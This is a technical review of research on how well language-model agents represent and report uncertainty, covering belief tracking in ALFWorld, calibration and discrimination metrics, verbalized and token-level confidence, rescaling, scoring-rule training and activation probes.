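Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether agents benefit from a record of what they don't know. They used ALFWorld, where an agent might have to find an egg, heat it and put it somewhere, but can't see what a cupboard or fridge holds until it goes there. The researchers wrote a program that tracks the state of the house and answers the agent's questions without using up a turn.

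One version of the program stored only facts: where the agent was, what it held, which places it had searched and what it had seen there. When asked about an object the agent hadn't seen, it replied that nobody had observed the object yet. The other version also kept a probability distribution over the target object's location. It began with equal probabilities for every place where the game's rules allow the object to start. When the agent searched a place and didn't find the object, the program set that place's probability to zero and rescaled the rest.

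The test covered two models under two sets of instructions. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, while ReflAct has it reflect on its state and goal before each action. Each agent had 30 actions per task, and the percentages are the tasks completed at the first attempt:

| Agent | No tracking program | Remembered facts | Facts and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
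| ReAct, Qwen3-14B | 76.1% | 76.1% | 90.3% |
| ReflAct, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| ReflAct, Qwen3-14B | 76.1% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The distribution did better than remembered facts in every row, by 4.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The facts accounted for most of the total gain only for Llama with ReAct. Successful runs also became slightly shorter. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the belief itself matters, not just better memory.

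However, the beliefs were correct by design. Kumar and colleagues wrote the state, the starting distribution and the updating rules by hand, to test whether an accurate belief helps before asking how a system could learn one. This gave the agent a lot of information. In one task, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the egg already was. Without the distribution, the agent searched the fridge, counters, cabinets, drawers and stove until it ran out of actions. With the distribution, it learned that only seven of the kitchen's 25 places could hold an egg, each with a probability of 0.14. After it had searched most of them, the program gave the sink and the garbage can a probability of 0.5 each, and the agent finished in 20 steps.

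These probabilities add nothing to a plain list of candidates. In ALFWorld they start equal and stay equal as searched places are removed, so "seven places at 0.14 each" means the same as "one of these seven places". The version with remembered facts lacked both the list and the game's placement rules. The experiment is good evidence for giving an agent a correct set of alternatives, but it can't show that the agent gained from having probabilities. A third version with the list and no numbers would have tested that.

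The benefit was also smaller for the strongest model. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 91.0% to 94.0% with ReAct and from 91.8% to 95.5% with ReflAct, in single runs and without a facts-only comparison. In a second game, ScienceWorld, agents carry out school science experiments and earn up to 100 points. Adding the belief program raised the two smaller models' average scores by 6 to 15 points, while Sonnet's stayed at about 91 or 92. Kumar and colleagues think a large enough model can keep track of simple situations by itself.

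### What the probabilities leave out

A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. Murphy's agent begins at 0.5 because it has no evidence, and it might return to 0.5 after finding strong evidence on both sides. His confidence field and evidence lists can distinguish the two cases. ProbView, an earlier database system that Green and Tannen discuss, stores an interval instead of a single probability, so a developer could record 0.2 to 0.8 in the first case and 0.45 to 0.55 in the second. No choice of format can settle whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right.

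Most of these records also have no place for the probability that every listed candidate is wrong. This does no harm in ALFWorld, where the program knows every location in the house and the object must be in one of them, or with Murphy's questions, which have only two answers. BeliefMem's list of candidates is open-ended, but its scores have no fixed total, so a score of 0.7 for a single candidate doesn't imply a 0.3 probability that the answer is something else.

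An agent investigating an outage can easily miss an explanation. If it lists only the two original alternatives, a test that clears host A raises the probability of the network fault on B to 1. If a second test then clears host B, both probabilities are zero, and rescaling them to sum to 1 means dividing zero by zero. The developer can avoid this by adding an entry called "other", so that the probabilities are, for example, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. If the tests clear both hosts, "other" rises to 1 and the program can report that it needs a new explanation.

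The difficulty is deciding how the probability of "other" should change before that point. After the first test, it is 0.10/(0.36 + 0.10), or about 0.22, if an unlisted fault would always leave host A clean, and about 0.12 if it would do so only half the time. The developer has to choose between such assumptions without knowing what the unlisted fault is.

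## Testing whether a confidence field tracks real uncertainty

Suppose the outage record also has a "confidence" field, and the agent writes 0.9 in it. A type check can confirm that 0.9 is a number between 0 and 1, but not that it reflects real uncertainty. To test that, the developer has to decide what event the number refers to, collect many answers that someone can check, and compare the numbers with the outcomes. A single outcome isn't enough, because even if the confidence values are accurate, answers marked 0.9 should be wrong about one time in ten.

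### Fixing the event

In a record with four other fields, a confidence of 0.9 could be the probability that the cause is right, the probability that every field is right, or the share of fields that are right. If each of the four fields is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole record is right with probability 0.9^4, or about 0.66. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same ambiguity in long texts, where 80% confidence can mean an 80% chance that the text is entirely correct or certainty that 80% of it is correct. The paper predicts a separate score for each aspect of quality. A developer can likewise attach a number to each field, or define one number to cover the whole record.

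The wording of the prompt can also make it unclear what event the confidence score refers to. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked models for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct". Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models that the bottom of the scale meant "no confidence" and the top "absolute certainty". A model that guesses blindly among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so it could reasonably write 25 under Kim and Kang's wording and 0 under Dai and Wang's. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked how likely the answer was to be correct, but described 70 as "moderately confident", which is vaguer than a 70% chance.

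The developer also needs a rule for what counts as correct, such as whether "host A" is a right answer when the true host is "A". Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it matched a reference answer or if one contained the other. When they required an exact match, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average. The stated confidences were already above accuracy and did not change, so the stricter grading alone made the models look more overconfident.

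### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Confidence scores can have either property without the other, and researchers measure the two differently.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The Brier score is the average squared gap on which Murphy's index for forecasts is based. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the numbers rank the answers:

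```
ECE    =  sum over bins of  (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|
Brier  =  average over answers of  (confidence − outcome)²      where outcome is 1 if right, 0 if wrong
AUROC  =  share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence (a tie counts half)
```

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher number than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose an agent gives ten answers and seven are right:

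| Confidence the agent writes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the seven right answers, 0.3 for the three wrong ones | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.9 for six right answers and one wrong one, 0.4 for the rest | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

If the agent always writes 0.9, all ten answers fall into one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Each of the seven right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each of the three wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 2.5 and an average of 0.25. Always writing 0.7 reduces the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.21. But either constant gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so sorting the records by confidence doesn't help an overseer decide which to check.

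If a share p of the answers is right and the agent always writes confidence c, its Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². For p = 0.7 and c = 0.9, that is 0.21 + 0.04. The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the agent can't improve its score by exaggerating. The remaining 0.21 can fall only if the agent writes different numbers for different answers.

If an agent gets seven of ten records right, writing 0.9 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones gives it a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than writing 0.7 for all ten. But an overseer with time to check three records would find all three errors by starting with the lowest numbers. If every record had 0.7, three random checks would find 0.9 errors on average. Discrimination, meaning how well the number separates right records from wrong ones, therefore matters most when a person uses the number to choose which records to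 review, and calibration matters when a program uses it as a probability, for example to weigh the harm of a wrong repair.

Ten answers are enough to explain the measures but too few to judge an agent. An agent whose 0.9 confidence is exactly right would still get seven or fewer out of ten correct about 7% of the time, but it would almost never get seventy or fewer out of a hundred.

### Numbers that track the question and ignore the answer

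Good scores on all three measures can still hide a serious weakness. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers to each. One of their artificial confidence estimators knew how hard each question was but ignored the answers. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question exactly the same number. (An estimator that wrote 0.5 every time had an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5.)

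Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on eleven language models. Most methods gave steady scores when only the wording of a prompt or an answer changed, but they often failed to give different scores to answers with different meanings. This would be a problem for an agent that has to weigh a database fault on A against a network fault on B, because both are answers to the same question.

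Kim and Kang tested the same ability by giving models answers and asking only for the probability that each was correct. On average, models rated the correct reference answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer was rated higher in 32% of pairs, the wrong answer in 22%, and the two tied in 46%. Choosing the higher-rated answer, and guessing on ties, would therefore be right in about 55% of pairs.

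The spelling of an answer affected the models' confidence more than whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. The standard form was also much closer to what the models tended to write. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, without being told where either came from. A developer who has one model fill in the record and another add the confidence should therefore test that arrangement separately.

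These models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and answered short questions without reasoning first. Larger models may separate the candidates better.

### How the verdict changes for the same answers

A developer with access to a model's probabilities can use those assigned to the tokens of its answer as a measure of confidence, instead of asking the model for a number. Researchers have long compared this token confidence with stated confidence and disagreed about which is better. Kim and Kang show that part of the disagreement may come from the researchers' measurement methods.

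They used five open models and four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 settings. In each setting they fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the correctness label. Then they changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. In one case this was the bare question, and in another it was the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. The averages over the 20 settings were:

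| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher average AUROC than token confidence after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better signal changed by enough for the statistical intervals to support the change. Under ECE, the better signal also changed in 8 settings.

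The two ECE values for token confidence are nearly equal, but they come from opposite errors. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, below the model's accuracy in 18 settings. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. A program that sends every record with a score below 0.5 to a human could therefore send most records under the bare question and few under the original prompt, even if the answers were identical.

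Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short answer, which was enough to reverse the AUROC comparison on average. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the prompt to the start of the model's reply changed the comparison only slightly. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score under the prompt that produced the answer if the model is scoring its own work, and setting any threshold under the prompt that will be used in practice.

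The comparison was steadier when the model chose from a list of options and replied with a letter. The AUROC gap moved by only 0.043 on average, and the same signal was always better. A field with a fixed list of values, such as "database" or "network", resembles this format, so token confidence may be easier to test there than in a field that accepts any string.

### Favourite numbers and the choice of scale

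Stated confidence usually clusters on a few values. Dai and Wang asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer, on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions:

| Model | Most frequent value | Share of answers with its three commonest values | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 81% | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 76% | 0.11 |
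| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 79% | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 72% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 68% | 0.17 |

GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the cases where it reported a confidence of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 79% of the cases where it reported 100. A threshold can't separate answers with the same value, so if Gemini reports 100 on two answers out of three, a reviewer can't use the field to choose among those answers. Clustering also leaves most of the bins used to calculate expected calibration error (ECE) nearly empty, which makes their accuracy estimates unreliable.

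Dai and Wang nevertheless report fairly high AUROCs, including 0.79 for Gemini, a figure that is hard to reconcile with their other results. When Gemini gave a confidence of 100, it was right 79% of the time, barely above its overall accuracy. If the averages described a single set of answers, about two-thirds of the errors would have a confidence of 100, and the AUROC could not exceed 0.57 even if the model ranked all its other answers perfectly. Averaging over three datasets may explain some of the difference, but the ranking results need confirmation.

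The choice of scale affected how informative the models' confidence scores were. Dai and Wang measured this with a ratio from signal detection theory, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. A ratio of 1 means that no information is lost. They tested scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the 0–20 scale had the best average ratio. Moving from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95, LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79. The coarser scale may lose little precision, because it has 21 values and the models had used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on the 0–100 scale.

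Models adapted poorly to unusual limits. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, their reports still clustered near the top. A report of 90 means 0.9 on the usual 0 to 100 scale but 0.75 on this one, so a developer who changes the limits can't assume the model will adjust its numbers. Models also still tended to report round numbers on odd ranges such as 0 to 73. A type check accepts all of these values, and a narrower range in the schema would only make the clustering harder to notice.

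### Calibration on a hard exam

The most widely published calibration figures for leading models come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The prompt asks for a final answer and a confidence estimate, and Scale Labs' leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. RMS error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. If half the answers have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 0.4, the ECE is 0.2 and the RMS error is 0.28.

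In late 2026 the highest accuracy on the board was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next entry had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, the lowest of any model. The board gave no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 46.1%. Some of the other models were:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Average confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
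| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |

The last column adds accuracy and calibration error. Average confidence can't exceed this sum, because the RMS error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The column helps separate better self-assessment from better answers. When the exam first appeared, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. A model that always reported 90% confidence would have had an error of 85 with 5% of its answers right and 45 with 45% right, even though its self-assessment hadn't improved.

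Some of the improvement must be real. The entry with an error of 20 gave an average confidence of at most about 67, yet it had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose error was 51. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) had already reported that these two models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. But the board doesn't measure discrimination. A model with 46% accuracy could bring its calibration error to about zero by writing 46 beside every answer.

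How the organisers chose questions also makes models look overconfident. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple choice. Errors in the answer key have the same effect, because right answers get marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The benchmark's team partially replicated the finding.

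Figures from this exam are therefore weak evidence about an agent that fills in routine records. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which models were overconfident on average and most overconfident on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. These errors can cancel out when easy and hard cases are pooled. If an agent writes 0.8 for every answer, and gets 95% right on an easy set and 65% right on an equally large hard set, the combined ECE is zero, although the gap is 0.15 on each set. The developer should test the field on the agent's own kind of work and report easy and hard cases separately.

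### Confidence inside a schema

There is little direct evidence on confidence fields in structured output. Kim and Kang had their models begin lines with "Guess:" and "Probability:", and Dai and Wang asked for a whole number after the answer. Scale Labs used structured decoding, but for a second model that grades the responses. None of them compared a confidence field in an enforced schema with the same request in prose, so a developer can't assume that the error rates they reported also hold for a JSON record.

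There are good reasons to expect a difference. Kim and Kang's results show that changing the instruction can change both the level of token confidence and its ranking of answers, and a request for JSON is a change of instruction. The order of the fields could matter too. If "confidence" comes before "cause", the model writes the number before the answer it is supposed to describe.

A fair comparison would have the same model state its confidence in the same fixed answers in three ways: in prose, in JSON by instruction alone, and in JSON under constrained decoding. Kim and Kang's reporting checklist covers most of what such a study would have to publish, including the full prompt, the correctness rule, the bins used to compute the ECE, and a ranking measure such as AUROC. They also advise naming a winner only when the statistical intervals support it.

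Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, use a format closer to that of a record. They asked models that can read images to give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, in a fixed template that a program could parse. They deliberately didn't require these numbers to sum to 1, so that a model can give several options high numbers when the question is ambiguous, or give all of them low numbers when it doesn't know. The token probabilities they compute for the same options, by contrast, always sum to 1.

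Suppose the outage agent writes 0.9 for "database" and 0.6 for "network". A program can rescale these to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they sum to 1. But if the agent writes 0.1 for each, rescaling gives 0.5 for each and hides the agent's doubt about both causes. Saving the original numbers and testing the rescaled ones separately is safer, since rescaling can change both calibration and discrimination.

When a response lacked a confidence value, Dang and colleagues entered 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A program that later reads 50 has no way to distinguish a value the model wrote from one that was filled in. Making the field compulsory would not solve this, because a model under constrained decoding has to write a number even when it has no basis for one. A schema that allows blanks and documents what they mean keeps missing values separate from reported ones.

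When a model extracts data from documents such as invoices, a confidence score for each field could let a reviewer check only the doubtful ones. The question-answering studies above do not test this use, and pooled metrics can make the scores look more useful than they are. Suppose a model reads invoice numbers correctly 99% of the time and supplier names 60% of the time, and it always writes 0.99 beside the number and 0.6 beside the name. With equally many of each, the pooled ECE is zero and the pooled AUROC is 0.80. But within each field the AUROC is 0.5, so the reviewer knows that names are risky but not which names are wrong. Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulation, which concerned questions rather than fields. The developer can detect it by calculating AUROC separately for each field.

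Token probabilities can provide a confidence score for each field without asking the model for one, but the developer has to decide how to combine them. If a supplier's name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the first token gives 0.9, the product of all three gives 0.41 and their geometric mean gives 0.74. Kim and Kang found that using the first token instead of the geometric mean changed the ECE gap between token probabilities and stated confidence by 0.054 to 0.060 on average, much less than changing the prompt did.

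With constrained decoding, developers must also choose whether to record token probabilities from before or after masking. In the earlier outage example, the mask raised the probability of "database" from 0.3 to 0.6. A developer who saves only the 0.6 loses the evidence that the model gave a higher probability to an answer outside the schema. Where the grammar permits only one token, such as a required quotation mark, the probability after masking is always 1. Including these tokens in a field's average would raise its confidence whether or not the value was right.

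## Where a confidence number comes from and what improves it

Suppose tests show that when the outage agent writes 0.9, its records are right only 60% of the time. The developer's options depend partly on where the number comes from. It may reflect the model's already computed assessment of its answer, or it may be text that merely looks plausible after an answer. In the second case, no arithmetic on the number will help an overseer find the wrong records.

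### What happens inside the model

At each token in a text, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, using only that token and the ones before it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow to find out when a model assesses its answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model with more than 60 layers, a trivia question and the short answer it had produced earlier. The answer was followed by a line break, instructions to rate confidence, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. If the model assesses an answer only on request, changing the activations at the line break should not affect the rating in any systematic way, because the request comes later.

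The researchers intervened in three main ways. Activation steering adds a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases, to see whether the stated confidence changes accordingly. Activation patching corrupts the input and then restores the original activations at one position, to see whether the stated confidence recovers. Noising replaces the activations at one position with an average over many cases, to see whether the stated confidence changes.

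All three had an effect at the line break and at the colon, and none at the token just after the line break. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, so the information appears beside the answer first and reaches the colon later. The researchers also copied line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell although the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking its access to a control token, which is evidence against the model assessing its answer afresh at the end.

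The stored information was also more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. But the stated confidence was no better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar weakness when the same model answered multiple-choice questions. Activations just before the answer predicted the stated confidence well, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence, and there was no sign that it had better, unreported knowledge of which answers were right. A confidence field can therefore reflect a real internal assessment and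 still mislead the overseer if that assessment is poor.

Patching the line break restored only part of the lost confidence, and noising it disrupted confidence only partly, so Kumaran and colleagues consider the line break the main route to the number but not the only one. Their high- and low-confidence cases also involved different questions, so the steering direction may partly reflect how hard a question is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter design that derives the direction from high- and low-confidence responses to the same question.

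Most of the tests used short answers without a chain of thought. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, patching again pointed to the line break, but noising it had little effect, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information. None of the experiments used a JSON record, where, before writing the answer, the model may read in the schema that a confidence field will follow.

### Rescaling the numbers afterwards

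The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone. The developer collects checked answers and fits a formula that turns each stated confidence into a better one. The two standard formulas are easiest to follow in odds, where a confidence c has odds of c/(1 − c):

```
temperature scaling:   new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)
Platt scaling:         new odds = e^b × (old odds)^a
```

Suppose the agent writes 0.9 on 100 records, of which 60 are right, and 0.8 on another 100, of which 40 are right. These confidences correspond to odds of 9 and 4. A temperature of T = 2 takes the square roots of the odds, giving 3 and 2, or confidences of 0.75 and 0.67. No temperature can bring 0.8 down to the correct 0.4, because any root of a number above 1 is still above 1, which keeps the confidence above 0.5. Platt scaling raises the odds to the power a and also multiplies them by e^b. With a = 1 and e^b = 1/6, the odds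 become 1.5 and 0.67, and the confidences become the correct 0.6 and 0.4.

This reduces the expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0, but the AUROC stays at 0.60. Both formulas are strictly increasing (for a positive a), so they don't change the ranking of the records. An overseer with time to check 100 records would pick the same 100 and find the same 60 errors.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this result for a single formula applied to all the numbers. Separate formulas for invoice numbers and supplier names could change the order between the two fields, but not within either. The paper tests the result's consequences on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).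 Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests, even when accuracy was close to chance.

Gemma3-1B, for example, got 25.5% of the ARC questions right and had a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. But the model's AUROC was 0.516, so even the rescaled confidence scores gave an overseer almost no help in telling right answers from wrong.

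Shen also asked when a program could safely accept a model's answers and send only the rest to a person. The program uses 200 checked questions to choose a confidence threshold. It accepts a threshold only if a statistical bound shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate above it is within a set limit. With a limit of 20%, three of the 22 combinations of model and test passed:

| Model and test | Errors among all answers | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
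|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC, the two models passed mainly because they were accurate. The confidence field made a real difference only on TruthfulQA. No combination passed with a 10% error limit, partly because 200 questions are few for such a strict test. Even if every answer above a threshold is correct, meeting that limit requires 29 checked answers, or 57 if the program chooses among twenty thresholds.

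The thresholds did not carry over to new tasks. When Shen applied the ARC thresholds to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each task reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but left Llama3.1-8B about 30 points over. Rescaling gives the overseer numbers that work as probabilities for one model on one kind of task, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model or kind of task.

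### Training with a scoring rule

A developer who can train the model can try to change the confidence it states, but some penalties encourage exaggeration. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty is 0.42 for writing 0.7 and only 0.30 for writing 1. The Brier score squares the difference, which makes the average penalty 0.21 for writing 0.7 and 0.30 for writing 1. For a true probability p and a stated confidence c, the average Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

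*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Brier score to models that write their confidence as a token. It calculates the squared error for each number from 0 to 100 and averages these errors, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. If the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "40" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.68. Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right. The developer needs to know only whether each answer was right, not what the confidence should have been.

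Training took four minutes on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. The averages over the four other datasets show how far the improvement carried over:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
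| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

A single rescaling formula could not have produced the higher AUROCs. The training also helped when the models had to answer "high", "medium" or "low", a format that suits a field with a fixed list of values. It may also help with models that the developer can't train. A trained Llama model rated GPT-4o's answers with an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings.

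*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same score in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates complete answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Many such systems reward only correctness, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The paper's method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier penalty from a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true probability p of being right then receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so its reward still rises when it is right more often.

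*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can grow without limit. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average.

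However, a model can learn only from the numbers it tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before training, three models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They prove that training changes a number's probability in proportion to how often the model already writes it. If 0.3 appears once in a thousand responses, training hardly changes its probability, even when 0.3 would be the right number. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

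Their remedy, CalibSFT, gets the model to use a wider range of numbers before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target halfway between the share of right answers and its own result. If 20 of the 50 are right, the targets are 0.7 for the right responses and 0.2 for the wrong ones. The model then trains on an equal number of responses for each target, but learns the reasoning only from right ones. For Qwen3-8B, which Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, the results were:

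| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but in this table it is 0.10 higher on mathematics than without training. The narrow range of numbers seems to limit discrimination without preventing it from improving. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but in this table it does so only on the other tasks. Training improves the numbers in the record itself, so an overseer doesn't need to run an extra program. On unfamiliar tasks, though, even the best version had twice the calibration error it had on mathematics,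 and its AUROC was only 0.05 above the untrained model's.

### Reading confidence from activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can compute a confidence score from them instead of using the number the model states. A linear probe does this by multiplying each activation at a chosen position by a weight and adding up the results. The developer fits the weights on answers that someone has already checked, without changing the model.

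Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used the Brier score to train such probes on models that judge which of two responses is better. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the calibration error on held-out correctness questions was 0.131 for the stated confidence and 0.025 for the probe. On JudgeBench, a new and difficult test, the errors were 0.145 and 0.077. But on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe's confidence was too low, and its error was 0.067 against 0.045 for the stated confidence. The main gain for the overseer was in calibration, since the probe ranked the judgments on JudgeBench no better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.58 for both.

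Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to see how well they work on unfamiliar data. Their measure is 1 if the score puts answers in the best possible order for review and 0 if it does no better than chance. One of the most robust probes, a small neural network that read the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, had these results:

| What the probe trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
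|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mix of other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the probability of the answer's tokens | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the token probability only on the dataset it was trained on, and linear probes were sometimes even less robust. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports a similar drop for a linear probe trained on biographies, from a score of 78 on familiar material to an average of 62 elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues could train a working probe for each dataset, so the activations still contain the information. But the activations' relationship to correctness changes between datasets, so the old weights no longer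 fit.

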